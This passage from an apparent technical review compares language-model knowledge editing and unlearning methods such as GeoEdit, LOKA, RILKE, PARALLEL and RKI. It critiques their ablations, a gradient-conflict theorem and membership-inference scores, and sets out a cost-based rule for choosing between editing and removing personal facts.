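| GeoEdit with AlphaEdit | 88.1% | 82.1% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 48.6% | 38.7% |

GeoEdit improves on F-Learning mainly in preserving other facts. AlphaEdit still wrote more of the new answers into the model than GeoEdit did, but it relies on its Wikipedia sample, while GeoEdit needs no unrelated data. The two methods also work together, with AlphaEdit changing feed-forward layers and GeoEdit changing attention layers.

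In ablations on ZsRE, Feng and colleagues replaced one treatment at a time with the plain new update. In the last row, they kept all three treatments but gave every neuron the same weights, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=1$.

| Version | New answer | Paraphrases | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GeoEdit | 85.21% | 82.43% | 75.71% |
| No merging | 84.37% | 81.13% | 75.94% |
| No neurons left alone | 85.29% | 82.86% | 71.70% |
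| No forgetting | 82.57% | 79.40% | 75.45% |
| Same weights for all neurons | 84.91% | 82.04% | 73.73% |

Forgetting the old fact in opposed neurons raises the score on the new answers by 2.6 points, which supports the idea that the old fact interferes with the new one. Merging adds less than one point. Leaving the near-perpendicular neurons alone preserves other facts, as intended, and barely weakens the edit.

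This doesn't prove that the angle identifies the right neurons to leave alone, because changing fewer neurons tends to preserve more knowledge, whichever neurons they are. None of these four ablations tests this by freezing the same number of neurons at random. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues varied the thresholds using LoRA. Widening the protected range from 87–93° to 75–105° raised the score on other facts from 74.8% to 83.6%, but lowered accuracy on the new answers from 48.1% to 44.6%, close to the 43.7% before any update. A less selective way of limiting updates could produce the same trade-off.

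The map is also a weak point. The wide spread of angles on it, which Feng and colleagues treat as a sign that it reveals different kinds of conflict between old and new knowledge, could arise by chance. Random directions in two dimensions would give angles spread evenly from 0° to 180°. The angles also depend on where the origin is, which is arbitrary because the t-SNE objective depends only on the distances between points. Points at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 90° apart as seen from the origin. Shifting the whole map by $(1,1)$ moves them to $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, only 37° apart. The distances are unchanged, but GeoEdit would now merge the updates, whereas before the shift it would have left the neuron alone. Centring the map on the average point would remove the ambiguity but not solve the problem, because the average update isn't the same as no update.

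Accuracy also depends on the auto-encoder's size. In the LoRA runs, compressing to 1,024 numbers instead of the standard 512 reduced accuracy on the new answers from 46.1% to 25.4%, well below the unedited model's accuracy. The angle therefore depends partly on how GeoEdit measures it.

It is also unclear which procedure produced the published scores. The earlier version of the paper computed the angle from the compressed vectors without t-SNE, edited those vectors, and decoded the result. The revised version changed all three steps, yet its scores for GeoEdit and the ablations above match the earlier ones to two decimal places.

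### What the angle can decide

A selector couldn't use the angle to decide whether to edit or unlearn, even if the angle were measured perfectly. GeoEdit computes the angle from the model, the old answers and the new answers. Suppose Halloran moves house and the selector has both addresses. She might want the model to give the new address or to give neither. The angle would be the same in both cases because all three inputs are the same.

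If she only asks for her address to be removed, there is no new answer, so GeoEdit has no second vector to compare. The selector could use "I don't know" as the new answer, but then it would already have chosen removal. The same applies to the Rotterdam claim. Feng and colleagues list the need for old answers as a limitation and suggest getting them from the model's own output, but new answers have to come from the request.

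When the angle is obtuse, GeoEdit subtracts the old update and adds the new one. No branch only forgets, so an obtuse angle doesn't show that a fact should be unlearned rather than edited. GeoEdit uses a separate angle for each neuron, not for each fact, so it can merge at one neuron and forget at the next. Because it fine-tunes on a whole dataset, all the corrections in a batch share the same angles. These angles compare two answers to the same questions, which differs from measuring gradient conflict between separate editing and unlearning sets, where both kinds of request are present.

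The angle might help guide how to carry out a correction, by showing where the old answer interferes with the new one. Feng and colleagues concede that the angle alone can't fully separate new knowledge from disturbance to general knowledge, and they propose adding other measures, such as the vectors' lengths. For the employer request, GeoEdit would subtract the Corvin update wherever the directions were opposed, even if the model should still be able to output that Halloran used to work at Corvin.

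## LOKA: storing edits and removals together or apart

GeoEdit compares old and new answers to the same questions. A company maintaining a model is more likely to have a mixed batch, with new answers for some questions and removals for others. *LOKA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such batches. The system leaves the original model unchanged and keeps the updates in extra weight matrices, which it swaps in when a question needs them. It uses hidden states and gradients to choose where to store each update and which one to retrieve.

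### From a labelled batch to stored updates

A batch has three sets of question-answer pairs: edits with their new answers, removals with the answers the model should stop giving, and a retain set. LOKA stores the updates in four steps.

1. It runs the model on every question in the edits and removals and records the hidden state of the last token just before a chosen layer. Zhang and colleagues used the 27th layer of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.
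2. It sorts these hidden states into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Each cluster gets a memory, which starts as a copy of the second feed-forward matrix in the chosen layer. One cluster can contain both edits and removals.
3. It trains each memory on both tasks for one trial epoch, meaning one pass through the examples. For every small batch of examples, it records the cosine between the editing gradient and the unlearning gradient.
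4. If the share of negative cosines exceeds a threshold, the cluster gets two memories. One learns the new answers by ordinary training and the other unlearns the old ones with NPO. Otherwise, one shared memory holds both kinds of update.

For shared memories, LOKA uses the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which looks for a step that lowers both losses. Suppose the editing gradient is $(2,0)$ and the unlearning gradient is $(-1,1)$, with a cosine of about $-0.71$. A step against their sum, $(1,1)$, lowers the editing loss but makes no progress on unlearning. MGDA weights the gradients 0.4 and 0.6 and steps against $(0.2,0.6)$, which lowers both losses equally. A step can therefore help both tasks even when the cosine is negative.

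For each question to the updated model, a small text classifier based on BERT, an older language model, first predicts from the wording whether the question relates to the updates. If it doesn't, the original model answers. Otherwise, LOKA computes the question's hidden state and finds the nearest cluster. If that cluster has separate memories for edited and unlearned questions, LOKA compares the hidden state with the stored average for each group and uses the memory with the closer average.

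An error in this last comparison can cause harm. Suppose LOKA has stored Ruth Halloran's new employer as an edit and her home address as a removal, and somebody asks, "Where can I find Ruth Halloran?" If the question's hidden state is closer to the average for edits, LOKA swaps in a matrix that wasn't trained to forget her address. The published tests measure how well the classifier ignores unrelated questions, but not how often LOKA picks the right memory of a pair.

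### A theorem about conflicting gradients

Zhang and colleagues say that editing and unlearning conflict when

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_e^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_u\le 0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the editing loss and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the gradient-ascent loss for unlearning. They prove that this happens whenever the two sets of question-answer pairs are similar enough.

The proof compares average gradients. Let $g_e$ be the average gradient of $-\log P(y\mid x)$ over the edits, and $g_u$ the same average over the removals. Editing minimises this quantity and unlearning maximises it, so $\nabla\mathcal{L}_e=g_e$ and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_u=-g_u$. Let $C$ be an upper limit on the length of the gradient for any single pair, and let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two sets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no pair in common. Then

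$$\lVert g_e-g_u\rVert\le 2C\,d .$$

The theorem assumes that

$$d\le\frac{\max(\lVert g_e\rVert,\lVert g_u\rVert)}{2C},$$

which makes the difference between the two averages no longer than the longer of them. If $g_e$ is the longer one, then

$$g_e^{\top}g_u=\lVert g_e\rVert^2-g_e^{\top}(g_e-g_u)\ \ge\ \lVert g_e\rVert^2-\lVert g_e\rVert\,\lVert g_e-g_u\rVert\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Since $\nabla\mathcal{L}_e^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_u=-g_e^{\top}g_u$, the two tasks conflict. The same argument works if $g_u$ is longer.

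The proof is sound, but its assumption almost never holds. No gradient is longer than $C$, so neither average can be, and the right-hand side of the assumption is at most $\tfrac12$. For two sets of 400 distinct question-answer pairs, a distance of $\tfrac12$ or less means that at least 200 pairs appear in both sets, so the model would have to both learn and forget those answers.

A correction, which gives a question a new answer, doesn't meet this condition. "Who employs Ruth Halloran? Corvin Marine" and "Who employs Ruth Halloran? The port authority" are different pairs, so a batch that unlearns one and learns the other has $d=1$. The paper's example, learning new COVID-19 treatments while unlearning misinformation about them, fails the condition in the same way. Its TOFU and ZsRE experiments also fail it, because no pair appears in both the editing and the unlearning set. Treating each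 set as a sample from a wider distribution doesn't help with a correction, since the two distributions would still give different answers to the same question. A distance that counted near matches might give a useful theorem, but the theorem would also need to assume that similar pairs have similar gradients.

### When a correction doesn't conflict

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so corrections could still conflict without meeting it. For a one-word answer, though, they can do the opposite. Suppose a model gives Corvin a probability of 90%, the port authority 5% and one other company 5%. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the three output scores is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, minus the three probabilities:

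$$\nabla\log P(\text{Corvin})=(0.10,-0.05,-0.05),\qquad \nabla\log P(\text{port})=(-0.90,0.95,-0.05).$$

Their inner product is $-0.135$. Unlearning reverses the direction for Corvin, so the product of the two loss gradients is $+0.135$, and a small gradient step on either task also lowers the other's loss. This makes sense because probability taken from the old answer must move to other answers. The example covers only the output scores, and the gradients could still conflict in earlier layers.

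Longer answers can conflict because of the words they share. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, studied training that raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected answer to the same prompt. They found that the inner product of the two log-probability gradients grows as the answers share more tokens, though it can be negative for individual tokens. For example, editing in "She works for Corvin Marine" raises the probability of "She works for", while unlearning "She works for the port authority" lowers it. A conflict between such sentences may therefore have little to do with the facts in them.

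A conflict also needn't stop either task from succeeding. If $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the new and old answers' log-probabilities, Yuan and colleagues' analysis gives the following changes after one small joint step, up to a common factor:

$$\Delta\log P_{\text{new}}\approx\lVert a\rVert^2-a^{\top}b,\qquad \Delta\log P_{\text{old}}\approx a^{\top}b-\lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

If both gradients have length 2 and their inner product is 1, LOKA would record a cosine of $-0.25$ and count this as a conflict. A combined step still raises the new answer's log-probability by 3 units and lowers the old one's by 3, compared with 4 units each if the tasks took separate steps. The new answer loses probability only if $a^{\top}b$ exceeds $\lVert a\rVert^2$.

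Zhang and colleagues prove that when gradients conflict, one small joint step lowers each loss no more than a separate step would. The earlier preprint, *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented this as a guarantee that separate memories are effective. The published version sensibly drops that claim, because one can't predict the outcome of a whole training run from a result about one step.

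### Training on both tasks at once

To measure how often conflicts occur, Zhang and colleagues used the method from *LLM Surgery* (Veldanda, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tunes the whole model on both tasks together. It combines gradient ascent on unwanted text, ordinary training on new text, and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. They recorded the gradients while training on two TOFU batches. The cosine between the editing and removal gradients was negative in about 83% of training steps when the edits and removals concerned the same fictitious authors, and in about 75% when they concerned different authors.

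The small difference suggests that most of these conflicts don't come from overlapping facts. TOFU answers share a format and many phrases, and one task raises the probability of such text while the other lowers it. The sign of each cosine also depends on the labels, because relabelling the removals as text to learn would reverse their gradient. A selector therefore couldn't use the cosine to decide whether to edit or unlearn a fact, because that decision has to be made before the cosine can be computed.

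An experiment by Veldanda and colleagues gives some evidence on whether the two tasks interfere with each other. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 238 Wikipedia biographies. They then had it unlearn all of them and learn invented replacements for 119 of them. The table shows the percentage of three-option questions that the model answered correctly.

| Training | Old biographies | New biographies | Retained text | ARC-Easy (school science) |
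|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60.9 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 56.9 |
| Learning and retention | 62.3 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 56.3 |
| Learning, retention and unlearning | 41.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 51.9 |

Adding the unlearning term removed much of the old information without reducing how much the model learned about the new biographies. It did harm unrelated knowledge, lowering the ARC-Easy score by more than four points. This is a single experiment, but it includes the case that matters most for corrections, where the old and new information are about the same people.

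### LOKA's results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues built both TOFU batches from 40 of the dataset's 200 authors, with 400 edits and 400 removals in each. In the *in-profile* batch, every author has ten questions to edit and ten to unlearn. In the *out-profile* batch, 20 authors have all their questions edited and the other 20 have all of theirs unlearned. GPT-4o invented a new profile for each edited author, keeping only the name and gender, and wrote new answers to match. The remaining authors make up the retain set.

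No question appears in both the edits and the removals, so the batches don't test whether a model can forget the old answer to a question and learn a new one.

The table gives out-profile results for Llama 3 8B. GRACE and WISE, the two editors that keep updates outside the original weights, handled removals by writing refusals. The last three columns give ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the target answer the model reproduces in the right order.

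| Method | Truth ratio, removals | New answers | New answers, reworded questions | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| GRACE | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| LLM-Surgery | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| LOKA | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The truth ratio compares the average probability of several wrong answers, $w$, with that of a reworded correct answer, $r$, after adjusting for length:

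$$R=\frac{w}{w+r}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the model has no preference between the wrong answers and the correct one. Before the update, the score was 0.4192, meaning wrong answers were about 0.7 times as probable as the correct one. After LOKA's update, the unrounded score was 0.8044, meaning they were about four times as probable. LOKA's two scores for new answers average 0.8538.

LOKA clearly handles reworded questions better than GRACE, which gives the new answer to nearly every question in its original wording but fails when the wording changes. On Mistral 7B, LOKA's truth ratio was 0.52 and its average score for new answers was 0.79. On in-profile removals, its truth ratio for Llama 3 was also only 0.52, so a ratio of 0.80 isn't typical.

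The comparison with LLM-Surgery is less convincing. LLM-Surgery scored below the original model on new answers, although Veldanda and colleagues had used it to raise accuracy on new facts by nearly 19 points. Zhang and colleagues blame the unresolved conflict between tasks. But in their ablation, a version that fine-tunes Llama 3 directly, without any memories, scored 0.99 on the same new answers, so LLM-Surgery's poor result could easily come from the training settings. Some of the unlearning baselines also barely changed Llama 3. NPO, for example, moved the truth ratio only from 0.4192 to 0.4176.

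### How much the separate memories help

In the ablation, Zhang and colleagues added LOKA's components to Llama 3 step by step, using the out-profile batch. The text classifier's confidence threshold sends more doubtful questions to the original model.

| Version | Truth ratio, removals | New answers | New answers, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.302 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
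| Memories without clustering | 0.637 | 0.462 | 0.403 |
| Clustering | 0.761 | 0.977 | 0.784 |
| Clustering, confidence threshold | 0.792 | 0.971 | 0.758 |
| Clustering, conflict handling | 0.809 | 0.974 | 0.765 |
| All components | 0.802 | 0.972 | 0.764 |

Clustering by hidden state accounts for most of the improvement. With clustering and the confidence threshold in place, conflict handling raises the truth ratio by only 0.010 and the score for new answers by less than 0.001. Without the threshold, conflict handling raises the truth ratio by 0.048 but slightly lowers both scores for new answers. For comparison, the complete system's scores for new answers differ by 0.01 to 0.02 between this table and the main results. Conflict handling may help so little because out-profile edits and removals concern different authors, so many clusters may contain only one kind of update and have no conflict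 to resolve.

A test on Mistral supports the separate memories more strongly. As Zhang and colleagues raised the conflict threshold, LOKA split fewer clusters, and both editing and unlearning got worse. But splitting a cluster also changes the training settings. A memory for edits trains for 50 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, a memory for removals for 5 epochs at $10^{-5}$, and a shared memory for 20 epochs at $10^{-3}$. The separate memories may work better because each task gets settings that suit it. To rule this out, somebody would have to split clusters at random as often as LOKA does and compare the results.

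The text classifier also sent about 97% of MMLU questions and 96% of questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to the original model, so their answers couldn't change. It did worse when unrelated questions resembled the updates. After a batch made entirely of ZsRE facts, Llama 3's answers to unrelated ZsRE questions had a similarity of 0.82 to the original model's, compared with 0.97 after the out-profile TOFU batch.

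Separate storage also protects older updates, but the storage grows with every batch. When LOKA received ten batches in sequence and created new memories for each, its score for new answers was 0.94 just after each batch and only half a percentage point lower on all ten at the end. A version with a fixed set of 20 memories dropped from 0.81 to 0.61.

### Why an attack score of 0.24 isn't better than 0.5

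Zhang and colleagues also tested the removals with a membership-inference attack, which is meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The attack scores each text by the 10% of its tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the text was probably in the training data. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 1 means the attack always ranks the two correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

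Zhang and colleagues treat a lower AUC as better and report 0.2449 for LOKA on Llama 3, the lowest in the comparison. Lower is better while values stay above 0.5, as in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), where they range from 0.55 to 0.67. Below 0.5, a lower AUC gives an attacker more information. At 0.2449, the removed text gets the lower score about three times out of four, so an attacker can reverse the guess and get an AUC of about 0.76.

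| Model and data | AUC before the update | AUC after LOKA | After LOKA, guesses reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TOFU out-profile | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B, TOFU out-profile | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B, ZsRE | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

On three of the four rows, the attack was close to useless before the update, and LOKA made it work. On ZsRE, somebody with access to token probabilities could pick out the removed facts almost perfectly, because the model gives them unusually low probabilities. This could reveal that someone had asked for Ruth Halloran's address to be removed, though it wouldn't directly reveal the address. Somebody with a short list of possible addresses might also guess that the one with the lowest probability was real.

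Other work treats 0.5 as the target. *Delete and Retain* (2025), which tests unlearning in document classifiers, describes values closer to 0.5 as better for privacy. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses a different attack, which uses only the model's answers, and reports about 0.5 on TOFU for a model retrained without the forget set. The ideal value for the attack in *LOKA* might not be exactly 0.5, since the removed text and the comparison text could differ in other ways. Fine-tuning a fresh model without the removed TOFU facts would have given the right reference value.

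### The decisions LOKA makes

LOKA comes closer to being a selector than GeoEdit does, because at the end of retrieval it reads a hidden state and picks either an edit or a removal. But somebody has already made that choice before training, by labelling each update as an edit or a removal. The label determines the update's training loss. Hidden states then determine which cluster the update joins, and gradients determine whether the cluster's edits and removals share a memory, but neither can change the label.

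In principle, a selector could use the same lookup to label a new request, by copying the label of the most similar earlier request. This might work for home addresses if nearly everyone who mentions one wants it removed. It would be unreliable for employers, since one person may want the entry updated and another may want it removed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, use hidden states for retrieval in a simpler system called RILKE. It handles only edits and, like LOKA, leaves the original weights alone. For each edit, RILKE learns a small module that changes the hidden state $h$ at one middle layer:

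$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Ah+b-Rh).$$

$R$ has only a few rows, so the module can move the hidden state in only a few directions. During training, RILKE adds small random changes to $h$ and penalises any resulting change in the module's output. This helps the module handle rewordings, whose hidden states differ slightly from the original question's.

RILKE also stores the unedited hidden state of every edited question. When a new question arrives, it finds the stored state with the highest cosine similarity and applies the matching module if the similarity is above 0.9. Otherwise the original model answers. This comparison does the job of LOKA's text classifier and also selects the right update. Liu and colleagues report that RILKE matched more than 93% of reworded questions to the right module and filtered out more than 98% of irrelevant ones.

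After RILKE made 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, each with a long free-text answer, the model's answers to reworded questions had a similarity score of 0.96 to the target, compared with 0.67 for WISE and 0.52 for GRACE. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.2%. When Liu and colleagues clustered similar edits to share modules, storage fell from 96 to 29 mebibytes and the score on reworded questions fell to 0.90. Short facts were harder for RILKE, which scored 0.99 on the original questions but 0.71 on reworded ones after 3,000 ZsRE edits.

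These results are good evidence that hidden states can identify which stored fact a question is about. RILKE could probably store a refusal as the answer to a question about Halloran's address, but someone would have to choose that refusal. A reworded question that fell below the 0.9 threshold would go to the original model, which still has the address.

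## Systems that choose an update from the model's current state

LOKA receives updates already labelled as edits or removals. Other systems test the model first and then decide how to change it, which is closer to what a selector does. Two systems from 2026 do this for training, but neither can choose to unlearn. One sets how strongly the model learns from each example, and the other chooses the kind of training.

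### PARALLEL: how much to learn from each example

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *PARALLEL*, built a controller, a small neural network that decides how strongly a language model should learn from each training example. The model's own weights stay fixed, and a LoRA adapter does the learning. For each example, the controller receives:

- how well the model already predicts the right answer, measured by its loss on that answer and the share of the answer's tokens that it ranks first;
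- five statistics about the model's uncertainty, such as the gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens;
- the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

Of PARALLEL's inputs, only the hidden state is an internal representation. PARALLEL computes the others from the model's output probabilities, and it needs the right answer to do so.

The controller can skip the example, make a light update or make a strong one. A light update starts at half strength, which PARALLEL adjusts during training. Update strengths count towards a budget, which in the main tests was 30% of what full-strength training on every example would use.

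After each action, PARALLEL runs the same example again and calculates a reward:

$$r=(\ell_{\text{before}}-\ell_{\text{after}})+0.3\,(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-0.14\,w-0.4\,P .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the right answer, $A$ is the share of that answer's tokens that the model ranks first, and $w$ is the strength of the update. $P$ is above zero only when the controller is using up its budget too fast. Suppose $P=0$ and a strong update ($w=1$) lowers the loss by 0.20 and raises $A$ by 0.1. The reward is $0.20+0.03-0.14=0.09$, so updating was better than skipping, which has a reward of zero. If the loss had fallen by only 0.05 and $A$ had stayed the same, the reward would have been $-0.09$. The controller learns from these rewards through REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in similar situations if its reward was above the recent average.

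The table shows Qwen2.5 3B's percentage accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The two selection methods train at full strength on a subset of examples that uses the same budget.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example, full strength | 58.4 | 57.4 | 84.9 |
| PARALLEL | 56.9 | 54.0 | 84.2 |
| PARALLEL without loss and accuracy | 55.3 | 53.4 | 82.9 |
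| PARALLEL without uncertainty | 56.1 | 53.9 | 84.1 |
| PARALLEL without the hidden state | 54.7 | 52.4 | 83.9 |
| Random selection | 54.5 | 54.4 | 83.1 |
| Most uncertain examples | 52.1 | 51.8 | 84.4 |

On two of the three tests, removing the hidden state reduced performance more than removing any other input. This is some evidence that a controller can use internal representations to decide on an update, but the effect is small. The 2.2 points lost on ARC-Challenge amount to 26 of 1,172 questions, and Yoon and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison. On OpenBookQA, random selection beat the full controller by two questions out of 500.

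PARALLEL would need a different reward to choose between editing and unlearning. Every update moves the model towards the supplied answer, and the reward counts a lower loss on that answer as an improvement. When the model should forget an answer, a higher loss would be the improvement, so someone would have to label the examples meant for forgetting.

### Diagnosing why a model fails

*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible causes of a wrong answer: the knowledge is unavailable to the model, the model can't reliably access it, or the model can access it but not apply it. The paper's system, Recursive Knowledge Improvement (RKI), estimates which of these problems a model has and chooses training to match.

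RKI first turns a set of documents into a graph of related facts, then tests the model on parts of the graph. A multiple-choice question tests whether the model recognises a fact, and a fill-in-the-blank question tests whether it recalls the fact unaided. Open-ended questions test understanding, reasoning and application. RKI combines these results with a record of earlier training into a profile of the whole model. It then chooses among three kinds of training for the facts behind the failures:

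- more exposure to the facts, for example through further pretraining;
- practice in recalling them;
- examples that require the model to understand or apply them.

After training, RKI tests the model again and makes a new profile before the next choice. It relies only on the model's answers and the training record, not on hidden states. After the first round, the score for whether the model has acquired the facts goes to 1 regardless of its answers, because the training data contained all of the target facts.

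The tests support the idea that one kind of failure can have different causes. When the model failed to recall a fact, it still recognised the fact 37.8% of the time. The cause can also change while the failure remains. For some parts of the graph, the model failed the application questions both before and after the first round of training. In 57.1% of these parts, its pattern of recognition and recall had changed.

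Jiang and colleagues tested RKI with Qwen3 4B on HotpotEval, a public set of questions that combine several facts, and on 600 questions about a company's safety and compliance documents. RKI scored 32.7% on HotpotEval, compared with 26.8% for the best rival method, and 58.9% on the company questions, compared with 28.0% for the best rival. They also tested other training plans on the company questions.

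| Training plan | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 17.4% |
| Recall practice only | 23.2% |
| Random choice of training | 29.3% |
| Profile estimated once and never updated | 39.0% |
| Application training only | 48.0% |
| All the training data at once | 50.5% |
| Choice based only on which questions failed | 53.8% |
| RKI | 58.9% |

Most of RKI's lead over rival methods seems to come from its training data, because using all the data at once already gave 50.5%. Choosing with the profile scored about five points higher than choosing from the failures alone. An out-of-date profile did much worse than no profile, so a selector that handles a stream of requests should probably retest the model after each update.

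Jiang and colleagues don't give an explicit rule for choosing training based on a profile. The profile describes the whole model, so it can't show that the model lacks one fact about Ruth Halloran but has trouble recalling another. Because RKI is designed only to improve the model's knowledge, it treats a failure to give her home address as a weakness to fix.

### Systems that can delete

Searches of arXiv found no system that takes an unlabelled request and decides from internal representations whether to edit or unlearn. They didn't cover the rest of the web, so such a system may exist elsewhere.

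The closest system found, *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), manages a text memory outside the model. A language model reads new information from a conversation, along with related entries in the memory, and then adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. Suppose a user says he has adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained model may treat this as a contradiction and replace Buddy with Scout, while the trained one updates the entry to include both dogs.

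Yan and colleagues trained the manager by reinforcement learning on only 152 questions, rewarding it when a second model used the memory to answer a question correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, the answers scored 45.0 for word overlap with the correct ones. Mem0, an existing memory system, scored 30.4, and a version of the manager trained to imitate GPT-5 scored 42.8.

Memory-R1 chooses between correcting and deleting by reading text, not hidden states, and its deletions don't affect the model's weights. Its reward also gives it no reason to protect privacy, since deleting the entry with Halloran's address would lower the reward if somebody later asked for it. Among related systems, *Memory-R2* (2026) instructs its manager to delete an entry only if a new fact proves it false, "not merely outdated". In *AtomMem* (2026), disabling deletion barely affected results on question-answering tasks, most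 of which involved no conflicting facts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) trains agents to change a model's weights, and the agents see the current weights of one layer. They made a small image classifier forget the digit 7, reducing accuracy on that digit from 89.6% to almost zero without lowering accuracy on the others. They also reduced bias in a toxic-comment classifier. But the study doesn't edit facts or use language models, and the reward sets the agents' goal. In the digit experiment, the reward penalises accuracy on 7s, and reversing the sign of that term would reward the agent for recognising them.

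### What a selector would compute

A selector that isn't sure what a requester wants can compare the expected costs of its mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the requester wants removal. Suppose that editing costs 10 if removal was wanted, and unlearning costs 2 if a correction was wanted. These numbers, like all the costs and probabilities in this example, are invented. The expected costs are $10p$ for editing and $2(1-p)$ for unlearning, so unlearning is cheaper when

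$$2(1-p)<10p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\tfrac16 .$$

At $p=0.3$, for example, the expected loss is 3 for editing and 1.4 for unlearning, so the selector should unlearn even though the requester probably wants a correction.

When a fact is sensitive, it makes sense to penalize wrongly choosing an edit more than wrongly choosing unlearning. A later edit can fill the gap left by unnecessary unlearning, but nobody can take back a leaked home address. Edits leave some old answers behind. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after a single MEMIT update, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still gave the outdated answer to 8.6% of reworded CounterFact questions. For an outdated employer, unnecessary unlearning could easily be the worse mistake.

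A more realistic rule would include two other quantities. Let $k$ be the probability that the model holds the fact at all, since an address it never learned can't leak. Let $s_e$ and $s_u$ be the expected costs of the side effects of editing and unlearning. Then

$$C_{\text{edit}}=10pk+s_e,\qquad C_{\text{unlearn}}=2(1-p)+s_u ,$$

and unlearning is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{2+s_u-s_e}{10k+2}.$$

With $k=1$ and equal side effects, the threshold is still $\tfrac16$. If the model has only a 20% chance of holding the fact, the threshold rises to $\tfrac12$.

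Doing nothing has no side effects but leaves the request unmet. If an unmet correction also costs 2, then

$$C_{\text{neither}}=10pk+2(1-p).$$

With $p=0.1$, $k=1$ and both side-effect losses set to 3, the loss is 4 for editing, 4.8 for unlearning and 2.8 for doing nothing. Leaving the model unchanged is therefore the best choice, even though someone has made a valid request.

The selector could also ask the requester about the purpose. In the simplest version of the rule, with no side effects, a question that has a loss of 0.5 and always gets a clear answer gives a lower expected loss than guessing whenever $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.75. The selector would therefore need to be quite sure of the purpose before guessing.

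### Why the purpose has to come from the request

$p$ is the only quantity in this rule that the selector can't measure in the model. Jiang and colleagues prove a result about diagnosis that helps to show why. If two causes produce the same observed failure but have no best treatment in common, a rule based only on that failure can't be right for both, because it gives the same treatment for each.

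The model's current state also doesn't show what an update is for. Suppose one engineer wants the model to name her new employer, while another is hiding from a former colleague and doesn't want it to name any employer. The model might store both facts in the same way. A rule based only on those representations would then choose the same type of update for both engineers, and at least one of them would get the wrong one. Reading the model more accurately wouldn't help, because the difference is in what the two people want.

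The labels on similar past requests could still give the selector a reasonable starting value for $p$. But if 90% of past requesters wanted removal, a selector that always followed the majority would be wrong on about one request in ten.

Researchers avoid this problem by using a request format that shows the purpose. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) uses definitions in which only an editing request contains a new object, so software could distinguish editing requests from unlearning requests without running the model.

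The other quantities do depend on the model. Recognition and recall questions like RKI's give some evidence about $k$, and hidden states might add to it. For side effects, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose comparing the shift that an edit causes with the normal size of the model's activations. For each main direction $k$ of variation in a layer (here $k$ is just an index), they calculate

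$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n},$$

where $c_k$ is the shift along that direction, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ is the typical size of the unedited activations along it, measured on $n$ samples. A shift of 0.02 is twice the normal size in a direction where activations typically measure 0.01, but negligible where they measure 5. Edits can therefore badly distort the weak directions even if they are small overall.

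As edits accumulated, higher $R_k$ was associated with more damage to unrelated answers for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was 0.03. The published p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only nine data points. Distortion and damage may also both increase with the number of edits, in which case $R_k$ would add little to a count of past edits. A selector would also have to calculate the edit before it could measure the shift.

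### Leaving the model alone

*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) argues that developers shouldn't change a model's weights for small updates. It proposes Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a three-step method that keeps new facts in a text memory instead.

1. A retriever finds the stored statements most similar to the user's question.
2. The language model picks the statement that bears on the question, or replies that none does. This step matters because a question about the same person but a different fact can look very similar to a stored statement.
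3. The model answers with the chosen statement in its prompt, or answers the question alone if it found nothing relevant.

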